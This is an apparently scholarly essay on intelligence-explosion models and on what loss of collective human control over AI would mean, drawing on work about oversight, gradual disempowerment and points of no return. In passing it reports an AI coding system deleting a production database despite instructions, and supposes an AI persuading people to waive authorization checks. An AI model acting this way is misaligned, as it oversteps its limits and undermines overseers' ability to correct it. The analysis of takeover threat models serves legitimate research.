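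Such a course would not be a discontinuity in the mathematical sense, because no date on the curve separates finite from infinite capability. Historians could still consider it one if a few years brought as much change as a century had before. Even a measure that did reach infinity might mean little. Ord gives the example of a system's average time between errors, which goes to infinity when the system becomes perfectly reliable at one kind of task. The same improvement only raises its percentage of correct answers to 100, and the system may remain poor at everything else.

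### The population formula

In 1960, von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve to world population. Their formula made population inversely proportional to the time left before 13 November 2026. There were about 3 billion people in 1960, with 66 years to go, so the formula implied about 3.9 billion in 1975. The actual figure was about 4 billion. The formula's record would have looked excellent in 1975, even though growth had already begun to slow.

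The same rule implies about 2.4 trillion people one month before the date, when the actual population was a little over 8 billion. In October 2026 Li and colleagues noted that the date was a month away and world population was still finite. It cannot become infinite in a month, so the prediction has failed. Thorstad uses the case to warn against extrapolating rapid growth, and cites a United Nations projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

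Ord's argument gives a reason why the formula had to fail by 2026. Human generations last decades, so only a few could pass between 1960 and 2026, and each could add only a finite number of people. This shows that a good fit over fifteen years is poor evidence about what happens near the asymptote. Ord likewise concludes that measurements of AI progress over a limited period can neither confirm nor exclude an explosion unless someone already knows the form of the equation. The population argument doesn't show that AI progress will slow down in the same way, because machines may be able to shorten their generations.

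### How early could anyone detect an explosion?

Even if a real explosion were under way, people might recognise it late. The equation gives one date, but discoveries come at irregular times. Li and colleagues built a model in which improvements, which they call "ideas", arrive at random, at a rate that rises with capability. In their model, randomness affects when an explosion happens, but not whether it does. They set r at 1.39 and the initial doubling time at roughly 4.5 months. If each idea raises capability by 1 per cent, the explosion comes after 16.7 months on average, and nine times in ten it comes between 15.5 and 17.9 months. If each idea doubles capability, the average is 19 months and the corresponding range is 9.7 to 31.9 months.

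Uncertainty about r matters more. Under an illustrative spread of values based on the wide range above, r has about a 74 per cent chance of exceeding 1. Even if it does, there is a 15 per cent chance that the explosion takes more than five years, because r may be only slightly above 1.

They then asked how many ideas an observer would have to see to tell an explosion from steady exponential growth. The test favours the observer, who sees every idea as it arrives and knows both the starting rate and exactly how fast it would rise in an explosion. The observer decides once, with at most a 5 per cent risk of error either way.

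| Effect of each idea on capability | Ideas needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left before the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it by 1 per cent | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| Raises it by 10 per cent | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubles it | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Multiplies it by ten | 5 | 24.9 months | About 8 days |

When the answer becomes clear, a perfect observer still has most of the time ahead if progress consists of many small steps, but little time left if it consists of a few large ones. The model does not show which row applies to AI, because the size of an idea is a free parameter with no direct counterpart in the data. Real observers would see papers, experiments and product releases instead of ideas, and many of those turn out to be wrong or unimportant. But they might also have evidence that the model leaves out, such as direct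 access to a laboratory's work. Li and colleagues present the figures as illustrations, not forecasts, and the months in the table are not a reliable warning time.

### The missing term for control

The growth equation has no term for control. A is capability, k and r describe how it grows, and the generation time is the length of a loop. Suppose capability follows the same curve in two worlds. In the first, a public authority can halt every large training run within a day but has so far chosen not to. In the second, nobody can halt any of them. The same equation describes both worlds until someone in the first decides to stop the runs, when k would fall to zero. Because the equation treats k as a constant, it does not show whether anyone could stop the process.

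Li and colleagues extend the model with a second equation for "oversight capability", the output of research on monitoring and controlling AI. This is the closest thing to a control term. They compare its growth with that of AI capability, A. In one of their examples, AI capability grows only exponentially, with no explosion, yet oversight falls further behind even though almost all research effort goes into it. In another, AI capability explodes but oversight outpaces it because oversight research has better returns. So even within this model, avoiding an explosion is neither necessary nor sufficient for oversight to keep up. They add that treating the ratio of the two as a measure of adequate oversight is an assumption. Good monitoring tools would not help much if nobody had the authority to act on the results.

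Chalmers's work helps identify the missing step. He observes that people care about an explosion because of particular capacities, including doing science, creating weapons and taking over the world. Most of these do not amplify themselves, so they would explode only if they rose together with a capacity that does, such as skill at designing AI systems. Whether they would is a separate question for each capacity. In his later reply to his commentators, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers still separates the explosion from the question of control, defining a singularity as an intelligence explosion that reaches superintelligence, without mentioning who controls the machines.

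Luuk (2026) tries to supply the missing step in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. He defines a system's control as the set of actions it can carry out, given its permissions, tools, physical access and institutional authorizations. By this definition, an unintelligent system that can take decisive actions has more control than a brilliant one that can't act. In his simulations, artificial agents of different intelligence search for improvements by testing hypotheses. A superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one in a purely digital setting, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps required a slow authorization.

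The result partly follows from the set-up, because a test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is, and the agents cannot evade the authorizations. A real system might find a faster test or persuade someone to waive the rule. Luuk accepts that the delays offer less protection where everything happens in software. His separation of intelligence from control is still useful. For an intelligence explosion to end human control, machines must gain the power to act, or people must lose the power to stop them, and growth in A alone implies neither.

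Speed affects control indirectly, because people need time to respond. Suppose capability doubles every quarter and a regulator takes six months to review a new system. By the end of the review, the best systems would be four times as capable as when it began. Over the two years it might take to pass a law, capability would grow 256-fold. Ord lists other ways speed could do harm: AI capabilities may advance faster than safety research and public deliberation, larger jumps between models leave less chance to learn from the failures of moderately powerful ones, and a lead of a few months becomes a much larger lead in capability.

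Li and colleagues calculate how early a response would have to start. In their model with ideas that double capability, a response that takes twelve months has to begin while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months to have a 95 per cent chance of being ready in time. The illustration starts with an expected doubling time of 4.5 months, so on those numbers a twelve-month response that began on the first day would already be too late to meet that standard.

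People can respond faster if they decide in advance what to do. The measures Ord mentions include limits on how much capability may increase in a month and compulsory pauses when systems reach certain levels. If these worked, the hypothetical case in which people stop an explosion would become realistic. They would require reliable measurements and someone able to enforce the pause, both in place before growth becomes fast.

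Slower growth gives people more time to act, but not the power to do so. If capability doubled every two years, it would grow by only 19 per cent during the same six-month review. That would help if the regulator could then withdraw the system or order changes to it. If too much already depended on the system for anyone to switch it off, even a prompt and accurate review might make no difference.

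## What is collective human control, and did humanity ever have it?

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that most people who write about losing control to AI never define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not foregone conclusions, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world, or a range of states, that someone wants.

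Nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun would rise whatever people did. A lottery winner doesn't control the draw, because nobody can reliably win a fair lottery. Control also includes choosing the goals, so people who perfectly carried out someone else's plans would have only half of it.

Chin and colleagues distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to reach it. An entity can be a person, a company, a country or a loose group such as the world's mathematicians. A system can include machines, employees and laws, and it can overlap with the entity. For example, the United States set the goal of landing a man on the moon, and up to 400,000 of its workers formed part of the system that achieved it.

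### Feeding a country

An entity needs four things to be in control: the ability to set and change its goals, a working control loop, enough capacity to handle whatever happens in its surroundings, and parts that do not work against the whole. A country's food supply shows how these fit together. Suppose its people grow and eat a million tonnes of grain a month, the government keeps three million tonnes in reserve, and grain ordered from abroad takes four months to arrive. The government wants everyone to have enough to eat all year.

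That goal is attainable, but the government must be able to change the smaller goals beneath it. If the wheat crop fails, it must replace a plan for bread with a plan for rice. Chin and colleagues rank goals from operational ones, such as today's deliveries, through tactical and strategic ones to ideals at the top. A goal can move up the ranking. For example, finding food is normally an operational goal but becomes a strategic one in a famine. A government with a deadlocked parliament may be unable to change any of its plans, even if its granaries are full.

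A control loop consists of sensing, deciding and intervening, repeated for as long as the goal matters. For example, officials who manage a country's grain reserve survey the crops, decide how much grain to buy or release, and send it where people need it. Suppose blight destroys half the harvest. The country is half a million tonnes short each month, so the reserve will last six months. If the surveys reveal the loss within one month and officials order imports at once, the ships arrive after five months, with a month to spare. If officials take three months to notice, the ships arrive after seven, and people spend a month on half rations.

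Better surveys would not help if the blight destroyed the whole harvest. The reserve would then last three months, and even an order placed on the first day would arrive a month too late. The country would lack what the cybernetician Ross Ashby called requisite variety, meaning responses varied and strong enough to handle the disturbances that may occur. It would need a larger reserve, faster ships or crops that do not all catch the same disease. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. For example, a country with a full granary could feed people during a famine, but it will not do so if the law forbids anyone to open the granary.

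The last requirement is goal alignment. Farmers, merchants and lorry drivers have their own goals, which must serve the country's goal wherever they affect it. A merchant need not care about hunger if he earns his living by delivering grain. But when prices are rising, he may earn more by keeping it in his warehouse. The government could forbid merchants to store grain, but then nobody would hold any back for a worse month. Chin and colleagues think rules that keep the parts of a system aligned usually also reduce what those parts can do in an emergency.

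Control in this sense is relative to a goal. Chin and colleagues write f(g, s) = yes if an entity has a reasonable chance of reaching goal g and its system s is very likely to succeed. The entity is in control of g if f(g, s) = yes for at least one system available to it, so a country may control its grain supply but not its birth rate. An entity is in control in general if f(g, s) = yes for every pair of goal and system it adopts.

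People could satisfy the general version by wanting less. A population that asked its machines only for things they readily supplied would count as being in control, even if it could have obtained little else. Excluding foregone conclusions rules out goods the machines would have delivered anyway, but not goods people get only by asking. A better test would also consider how many different goals people could achieve if they adopted them.

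### Losing control when nobody gains it

Researchers who write about loss of control more often mean control over the AI system itself. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) sorts risks from 86 academic documents into thirteen categories. Its "control" category covers AI that acts against human interests because it is misaligned, out of control or rogue. Concentration of power, governance failures and irreversible social change are separate categories, but collective human control involves these three as well as the "control" category.

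People can control every machine involved in an outcome without controlling the outcome. Suppose that every grain merchant in a country buys through software, and that each program does what its owner tells it and stops when he switches it off. After a false report of blight, the programs buy grain, which raises the price, which leads them to buy more, until the shops are empty. Every owner still controls his program, but the country has lost control of its food supply. The programs have not gained that control, since none of them had empty shops as a goal. Something similar happened in the Flash Crash of 2010. According to Chin and colleagues, ordinary trading algorithms entered a rapid feedback loop and briefly crashed the stock market.

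AI can also weaken control by making people's surroundings harder to manage. Fake evidence is now easy to produce and hard to check, so a court may lose its ability to reach correct verdicts even though no machine helps decide them. Dependence on the same few suppliers is another danger. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88 per cent of the market for language models that businesses build into their own software. Merchants who rely on the same model could all make the same mistake at once, instead of different mistakes on different days.

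An operator can also lose control of a system without humanity losing collective control. If a trading program stopped responding to its operator after the exchange had cut it off, the failure would embarrass the operator but not affect other people's daily lives. Chin and colleagues argue that humanity could keep control of what it cares about without directly controlling its AI systems. This is plausible for weak or isolated systems, but much less so for a machine that could defeat every attempt to stop it, because people could then achieve their goals only if the machine didn't interfere. Chin and colleagues accept that no amount of strengthening human institutions would be enough against such a machine.

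It therefore matters who is unable to control a system. An AI system may escape the control of the company responsible for it while a regulator, a network provider or an army can still shut it down. If thieves steal the system, control passes from the company to them. Humanity has lost control of a system on every understanding of "collective" only when nobody can stop or redirect it.

Chin and colleagues' framework counts everyday events such as missed trains, damaged goods and lost elections as loss of control, and they say that AI far below superintelligence can already cause such losses. Loss of control in this sense is too common to define the singularity. The definition needs a much more serious loss, one that affects humanity's highest goals and its ability to change them, and from which humanity cannot recover. Chin and colleagues provide much of the basis for such a definition, because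 they insist on asking who has lost control and at what level, and they treat recovery as more important than avoiding every failure.

### Three meanings of "collective"

"Humans are in control" could mean that at least one person directs the machines, that humanity directs them through institutions that answer to its members, or that each person has a share in directing them.

Suppose that one family owns every farm machine on earth and feeds everybody well. Humans control the food supply, but no institution can overrule the family and nobody else has a share of that control. If an elected world council ran the machines instead, humanity would have institutional control, although any adults the council barred from voting would have no share in it. Now suppose that everyone has a plot of land and a robot to work it, but there are no common institutions. Each person controls their own food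 until a blight spreads from plot to plot. Nobody can order the infected fields burned, so people don't collectively control the blight, even though each has a share of control over food.

Loss of collective control makes most sense as the loss of control through institutions that answer to their members. This standard is demanding but possible to meet. If control by a single human ruler were enough, humanity would count as being in control even if that ruler used obedient machines to dominate everyone else. Requiring every person to have a real share of control would be too strict, because no large society in history would have met that standard.

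The difficulty is that humanity has few institutions of its own. Chin and colleagues concede that it has no central authority, explicit objectives or designed control loop. Its goals emerge from what billions of people and countless organisations do, and it can lose control through many small, often reasonable delegations, a process known as gradual disempowerment. They still treat humanity as an entity that can be in control, and their best example is the ozone layer. Scientists detected that it was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the ban allowed the layer to begin recovering.

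The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set a stricter standard in *Group Agency* (2011). For them a group is an agent if it has goals, forms a view of the world, and acts on both with reasonable consistency. Consistency is surprisingly hard to achieve by voting. Suppose that three ministers vote on whether to import grain:

| | Will the harvest fail? | If it fails, should we import? | Should we import? |
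|---|---|---|---|
| Minister A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minister B | Yes | No | No |
| Minister C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each minister is consistent, but the majority believes that the harvest will fail, that a failed harvest calls for imports, and that the country should not import. List and Pettit proved that no voting rule can always avoid such results while meeting a few conditions that look reasonable, such as giving every member equal weight and treating every question the same way. A group that wants to act as one agent therefore needs a further procedure, such as voting only on the first two questions and accepting whatever follows from the answers, even if most members dislike it.

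States, courts and companies have procedures of this kind, but humanity as a whole has none for most questions. The United Nations Security Council can bind member states, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. Humanity is therefore not a permanent agent by List and Pettit's standard.

Chin and colleagues avoid this result by allowing observers to infer a group's goals from its behaviour. In that sense, the field of mathematics has the goal of discovering mathematical truths, although nobody set it. This method is too permissive when applied to humanity, because if observers infer humanity's goals from whatever humanity does, almost any outcome could count as a success, including a warmer climate. Chin and colleagues admit that attributing goals this way is rather subjective.

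The ozone case does not depend on such inferences, because governments wrote their goal down in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and tightened the timetable as evidence came in. On ozone, humanity acted much like a group agent. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which Chin and colleagues also mention as a collective agreement, is a weaker example, because governments set a goal for greenhouse gases but global emissions kept rising. Humanity is best understood as a collection of group agents, mainly states, that can sometimes combine into a larger one for a limited purpose.

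### The case against any past control

Elias's doubt that societies have ever controlled their own development has a long history. The French thinker Jacques Ellul gave a severe version of it in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954. He used "technique" for every method that people adopt because it is efficient, from machine tools to office procedures. Ellul argued that once one method is measurably better than its rivals, people no longer really choose it. A farmer who refuses to buy a tractor, for example, must still compete with neighbours who have one.

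The political theorist Langdon Winner examined such ideas in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), though he did not think machines had wills of their own. One of his main concerns was what he called reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. He later wrote about the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California began developing in the late 1940s. The machine bruised soft tomatoes, so breeders produced tougher, less tasty ones. The harvester also suited only large farms, and the number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Winner did not think anyone had plotted this result.

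Reverse adaptation is a more serious problem for Chin and colleagues' account than ordinary failure is. People may reach all their goals, but if the available machinery shaped those goals, people may not have set them in any meaningful sense.

Other writers compare technological change to natural selection. *Are We Losing Control?* quotes the French philosopher Alain on the fishing boats of Brittany. Builders copy the boats that come back, so the sea is what really shapes them. By the same reasoning, teenagers may have shaped Facebook more than its engineers did. The comparison is a good argument against the idea that designers are in charge. But teenagers, unlike the sea, are people, so the Facebook example shows unplanned human influence rather than a lack of human influence.

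The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) turned the objection against the singularity in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, claiming that it had already happened, that it is usually called the industrial revolution, and that it was over by the end of 1918. His evidence includes unpredictable growth in technology, a disorienting transformation of human life, the fusion of people with machines, and vast, inhuman systems of information-processing and control, by which he means markets and modern bureaucracies. These systems expand relentlessly, he writes, and treat people "like straw dogs", including the people who make them up. The economic historian Brad DeLong took up the idea in his account of the period since 1750, noting that our ancestors would barely recognise the rhythm of work today, even in the oldest professions.

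Shalizi called this a "semi-crank pet notion", but it is a fair challenge. If humans lose control whenever an impersonal system determines how they live, they lost it before anyone had built an electronic computer. However, most of his checklist concerns speed and upheaval. Only the items about markets and bureaucracies concern control. He describes what those systems are like but doesn't show that people had any more control before them, and medieval peasants, for example, had no say in the price of grain either.

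The economist Robin Hanson doubts that humanity ever had much control to lose. In *Humanity Can't Steer Its Future Much*, a prize-winning essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compares humanity to someone clinging to a log in a fast river at night. People coordinate badly, and do worse as the scale and the period grow. There is no world government, and organisations rarely plan more than a decade ahead. Hanson concludes that the world would be almost the same today if our distant ancestors had never tried to influence it. In his posts on cultural drift, he adds that civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless people find a way to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation.

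Do the Math's *The Ride of Our Lives* (2022) makes a similar claim, comparing humanity to children on an amusement park ride whose ornamental steering wheel gives them the illusion of steering. It argues that humanity has never controlled the decisions that mattered most. Chin and colleagues, by contrast, say that humanity has largely been in control throughout history.

Their historical evidence is weak. They cite the spread of Christianity in Rome, and religious bans on pork and beef that suited local conditions, as examples of humanity slowly setting beneficial goals. But if a food taboo spread because the societies that kept it did well, nobody had to choose it for its benefits. It would have spread like the boat designs in Alain's example, where builders copied the boats that came back.

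### Degrees of control

The objection works best against the idea that humanity once had complete control, which nobody needs to defend. Chin and colleagues argue that absolute control is impossible for any entity. In their example, a shepherd controls a flock without directing every sheep. Even the swimmer in Hanson's essay can avoid a rock by looking ahead and moving in time.

The essay *On the emergence of history's reins* accepts most of what the sceptics say. It lists many forces that shape the world without anyone choosing the result, including arms races and markets. For example, many people separately want to eat meat, and this has produced factory farms that many of them find repugnant. The essay attributes the lack of steering to poor understanding, little concern for the distant future and difficulty cooperating. But it treats these as matters of degree, since people have some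 foresight, concern and ability to cooperate. Efforts to abolish slavery and found the United Nations did change the world, although partly in ways that nobody intended.

Hanson's point about distant ancestors also doesn't address present control. People in 2026 can close a dangerous factory even though people in 1870 could not choose the world of 2026. A control loop works by repeated correction, so an official who checks the grain reserve every month can keep a country fed without knowing what anyone will eat in a century. Collective control depends more on the capacity to notice and correct mistakes than on the capacity to plan the course of history.

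People have usually learned to control powerful things after building them. Hanson (2022), in *Foom update*, observes that people try to control the tools, firms and nations they create, but generally only once they have concrete examples to study. In the year 1000, nobody could usefully have worked out how to control cars or international courts. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, similarly argues that no past transition was a strict singularity, because new norms and institutions eventually made each disruption governable. This is a reasonable answer to Shalizi, since governments did learn to limit factory hours and regulate banks. But "eventually" could mean several generations, and people can correct a mistake only if they still have the power to do so once they understand it.

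Until now they have generally kept some of that power, because the large impersonal systems could not run without them. When right-wing officers seized Berlin and its government buildings in March 1920, workers went on strike and many civil servants refused to cooperate. The officers could not make the government work, and the coup collapsed within days. *On the emergence of history's reins* similarly argues that elites have had an economic reason to maintain democracy, because they needed workers' cooperation and consent to create wealth. Mass automation would weaken that reason.

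People could also check institutions because they understood the work inside them. No one person understood a whole ministry or market, but somebody understood almost every step and could object, delay or tell a newspaper when an instruction made no sense. If machines took over those steps, a ministry might issue the same orders, but nobody inside it would be in a position to refuse them.

Dependence on human labour did not give everyone a share of control. Plantation owners depended completely on the work of enslaved people, who had almost no say in anything. Workers can refuse only if they can act together and survive the consequences. Even then, they have only the power to stop things, which is much less than the power to choose a direction. Still, this power limits what a ruler or an impersonal system can do against the wishes of most people, and Ellul's and Shalizi's arguments do not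 show that this limit was absent.

The sceptics are therefore right that humanity has never fully controlled the course of its history. Institutions have controlled worldwide problems only in some cases, such as the ozone agreement and the eradication of smallpox, and most of these date from after 1945. The power to refuse is older and more widespread, though very unequal. A definition of the singularity by loss of control can rest on these limited capacities, since people can lose partial control, but it cannot assume that humanity was fully in control beforehand. The loss might also be greater than any during industrialisation, because people still had to run the factories and ministries.

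Humanity's control might also increase. *On the emergence of history's reins* describes a possible "Choice Transition", after which deliberate choice would govern which new forces shape the world. AI could help bring it about by improving foresight and cooperation. According to the essay, such a transition is very likely at some point, for some agent or group of agents, and whoever gained control this way would probably never lose it. If a well-informed democracy gained it, humanity would have more control than it has ever had, but AI systems could also gain it, with or without human consent.

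## When does handing work to machines become a loss of control?

People often hand work to machines and usually stay in control, because they can take the work back. If a city lets software run its waterworks, it can easily reverse the decision while the engineers who used to do the job are still on staff, since they could return to the control room the same afternoon. Twenty years later the engineers have retired, and the city depends on the software. It could still train new engineers, but that would take two years, and people would have to ration water in the meantime. The city would have lost control permanently only if it could no longer direct the software and had no realistic way of regaining that ability.

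Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) use a similar test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of the ways AI could bring about extinction, collapse or disempowerment. They count humanity as permanently disempowered only if it has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and has no realistic means of restoring it. Neither dependence nor temporary delegation is enough. People can keep that influence without supervising every action, provided they can shape the machines' main objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements.

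Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish people's present influence from the probability that they will avoid losing it permanently. A country that let machines run everything during a six-month emergency might have very little influence during that time but an excellent chance of getting it back. Another country might have plenty of influence today and be almost certain to lose it permanently.

It is hard to prove that a loss of control is permanent. If the city has trained no engineers after ten years, perhaps nobody has tried. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that failure to recover by some date does not show that recovery is impossible, and that anyone who claims a loss is irreversible has to explain why the realistic ways to recover would remain unavailable.

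A legal right to withdraw doesn't prove much either. The simple case for an off switch assumes that people will notice the danger in time, can reach the components responsible, and can stop them without causing a greater hazard. The last assumption is the weakest at the waterworks, because cutting the power would stop the water as well as the software. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested procedures for the changeover. If a city had its staff run the waterworks by hand for one week a year, it would be paying to maintain a skill it hoped never to need, but it would also find out whether it could still withdraw.

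### Severity and persistence

Losses of control also differ in how much harm they do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) places them on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm from continuing, which includes both preventing the AI system from doing more damage and interrupting whatever it has already set off. Repairing past damage does not count, so persistence is not quite the same as irreversibility. A fire that firefighters put out within an hour has low persistence, even if nobody rebuilds the house.

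Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. A "bounded" loss causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. A "strict" loss is maximally severe and permanent, and their example is human extinction.

Official definitions differ on whether a loss of control has to last. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped a production database after its users had told it not to change anything. This could count as a loss of control under the European definition but not under the report's, because people easily regained control.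 A definition of the singularity needs a loss that humanity cannot recover from, so only the report's stricter wording suits it.

The two axes, severity and persistence, are more useful than the measurements Stix and colleagues made with them. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They then used the same estimate for both axes, so their graph cannot show an event that is mild but permanent. A prosperous society that had permanently lost control over its decisions might suffer no economic damage, and would score close to zero on both axes. Stix and colleagues accept that economic damage is an imperfect measure, and they leave human disempowerment outside the scope of their work. Applying the axes to collective control would require measuring severity by how much of humanity's power to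 decide has been lost, and persistence by how hard it would be to get back.

### The point of no return

A permanent loss can become unavoidable long before anyone can see it. In 2020 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argued that the important date is the point of no return, which may come years before machines hold political power. He gave three examples:

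- A superhuman AI is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe. Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger.
- Weak and narrow AIs have spread through the economy. Their abilities are improving much faster than safety techniques, and they make so much money that political opposition defeats every attempt to slow down.
- AI is not yet good at much except persuasion, but persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that governments cannot take the risk seriously.

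In all three cases, people could still hold every public office on the day it becomes too late to prevent humanity's disempowerment. By Sienicki and Sienicki's standard, humanity would not yet be disempowered on that day, because it would still have influence over many things. The process therefore has at least two dates, one when disempowerment becomes unavoidable and one when it is complete. Similarly, the *Titanic* was doomed once it struck the iceberg but took more than two and a half hours to sink.

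Kokotajlo prefers the earlier date because it is the one that matters for deciding what to do, and he quotes Toby Ord making the same point about existential risks in general. This is also a good reason to date a singularity by the point of no return. If people declared control lost only once machines visibly ruled, the declaration would come too late to help anyone. The disadvantage is that well-informed observers might disagree about what people could still have done.

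Economic statistics would not settle their disagreement. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that AI takeover might happen before economic growth accelerates. Persuasion tools, for example, could ruin public debate without adding much to output. A singularity defined by loss of control could therefore come before one defined by faster growth.

His definition needs one change before it can apply to humanity. He describes the point of no return as the day when people working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it significantly, but this small group may run out of options while humanity still has some. In his first example, the other developers could decide not to build their machines, and in his second, voters could change their minds. Because collective control works through institutions, such an option should count if a parliament or a treaty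 could plausibly deliver it, even if campaigners have given up hope of it. It should not count if it would work only if everyone suddenly agreed.

Kokotajlo also allows that influence might fade over several years and may already be fading. In that case, there might be no single day when it became too late.

### An invented economy

A simple invented case shows how far apart the dates can be. Machines run 4 per cent of an economy's output at the start, and their share rises by 4 percentage points a year, so after t years it is

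4 + 4t per cent.

To take back control, people must switch the machines off and lose everything the machines produce. Society is willing to give up at most 20 per cent of its output to do this. The machines' share reaches 20 per cent in year 4, and after that, switching them off would lose more output than society is willing to give up. The machines do not run half of the economy until year 11.5. For the seven and a half years in between, people still run most of it and may see no cause for alarm.

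The result depends most on the assumption that people cannot rebuild the capacity they lose. If they could replace all of it within five years, the sacrifice would be temporary, and society might accept a much larger one. The economy would then depend on machines without having passed a point of no return. The example also assumes that people must switch off all the machines or none, that the parts of the economy they run themselves do not need the machines, and that their willingness to sacrifice never changes. The table changes one assumption at a time.

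| Change to the example | Reversal becomes unaffordable after |
|---|---|
| No change | Year 4 |
| People can replace half of the lost output at once | Year 9 |
| Switching off the machines also stops an equal amount of human-run output | Year 1.5 |
| The sacrifice society will accept shrinks by one percentage point a year | Year 3.2 |
| Society will give up half of its output | Year 11.5 |

In the last row, the point of no return falls on the date when machines come to run half of the economy. The 20 per cent limit depends on what people are willing to pay, and it could rise quickly if they became frightened. At the height of the Second World War, Britain devoted roughly half of its national output to the war. "Unaffordable" here means that society would refuse to pay, so if an economist announced in year 5 that control was gone, a government might prove the economist wrong by persuading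 people to pay more.

Even if people never change their minds, they have lost only the option of withdrawing. They could still stop the machines' share from rising without reducing their present output. They might also keep telling the machines what to produce. But the machines in the example might make decisions, unlike farmland, which every country also depends on. After year 4, people can no longer credibly threaten to switch all the machines off, so human control increasingly depends on the machines continuing to follow instructions. If the machines stopped following them, people would have no remedy they were willing to use.

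Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI can weaken voting, consumer choice and other forms of human influence as it replaces human work. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people could perhaps deal with such problems as they appear, because a slow process gives them time to understand it and powerful AI will help them respond much more effectively than they could today. People would surely understand the invented economy better in year 6 than in year 1, but by withdrawing they would lose 28 per cent of output in year 6, compared with only 8 per cent in year 1. Waiting is wise only if understanding improves faster than this loss grows, and in Kokotajlo's second example the money that AI earns makes a response politically impossible.

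### Vague boundaries and tipping points

People can lose control without there being an exact date when they lost it. In the ancient paradox of the heap, removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something that isn't one, yet someone who keeps removing grains ends up with no heap.

A vague boundary can also be fairly narrow. Suppose the most that society in the invented economy would give up to reverse course is somewhere between 15 and 30 per cent of output. The loss from reversal would then pass that limit sometime between year 2.75 and year 6.5, so year 1 is clearly before the boundary and year 10 is clearly after it. A referendum might reduce the part of this uncertainty that comes from ignorance, but no vote could remove the part that comes from vagueness about what counts as a realistic option. Year 2.75 is the safe deadline for anyone who wants to keep the option of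 withdrawing.

A gradual cause can also have a sudden effect. Imagine that a country trains all its water engineers at one college, which needs at least 30 students a year to stay open. It has 50 students now, and as machines take over the work, the number falls by two a year. After ten years, the college has 30 students and is still open. In the eleventh year it has 28 and closes, so the country stops training water engineers, even though the number of students fell by no more that year than in each of the ten years before.

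The college's closure is a tipping point with an exact date, although the country could still recover from it. For some years, retired teachers could come back and reopen the college. Eventually too few of them would be alive or remember enough, but nobody could say exactly when that point of no return had passed. A process can therefore have a clear tipping point even when its point of no return is hard to date, and the tipping point may be the more useful warning because people can see it.

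Gradual change can also be fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses the researcher Tom Davidson's forecast that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, a rise of almost 27 percentage points a year. Businesses would probably adopt AI more slowly than its abilities grew. But if machines took over output at that rate in the invented economy, their share would rise from 20 per cent to half in little more than a year, instead of seven and a half. People would then have very little time to notice that they had passed the point of no return.

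### Is control lost if people give it up willingly?

People might hand over control because they expect machines to use it better. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that it could be a grave mistake not to hand over control to AI that shares their aims. It adds that handing it over could increase people's effective control of their situation. That last claim is plausible if control just means getting good results, but control also includes choosing the goals. People who can never again change their instructions have lost that choice, even if they like everything the machines do.

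People have lost control, rather than lent it, if they cannot take it back. A patient who accepts a general anaesthetic gives a surgeon complete control for a few hours and regains it on waking. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to give up all his later freedom. Even if Mill was wrong and such a sale should be valid, the seller would still have no freedom afterwards. By the same reasoning, a permanent handover to machines would be a loss of control even if everyone had agreed to it, though it would not be a takeover and might not be a mistake.

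Some kinds of control may not be worth keeping. As Chin and colleagues note, the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) challenged the assumption that having control over AI is always good and losing it always bad. He argued that self-control is good, perhaps even for its own sake, while controlling another person is usually wrong, with slavery as the extreme case. An AI system that works as an extension of its users' agency raises no moral problem, since controlling it is a kind of self-control. Controlling a robot that looks and behaves like a human is more troubling. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever be persons, but he thinks complete control over a humanlike one would represent something wrong, while giving up control over it might be unsafe. His main answer is to avoid building humanlike robots without a very strong reason.

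Daniela Vacek (2023) replied that complete control is neither possible nor desirable, because a machine would lose most of its usefulness if people dictated its every step. People reasonably want considerable control, which is extensive but has limits. She also denied that controlling other people is wrong by default. Parents, employers and leaders of research teams all control others within the limits of their roles, and would be failing in those roles if they didn't. She is right that these examples weaken Nyholm's argument. But children grow up and employees can resign, so the examples would not justify permanent control over machines that really were persons.

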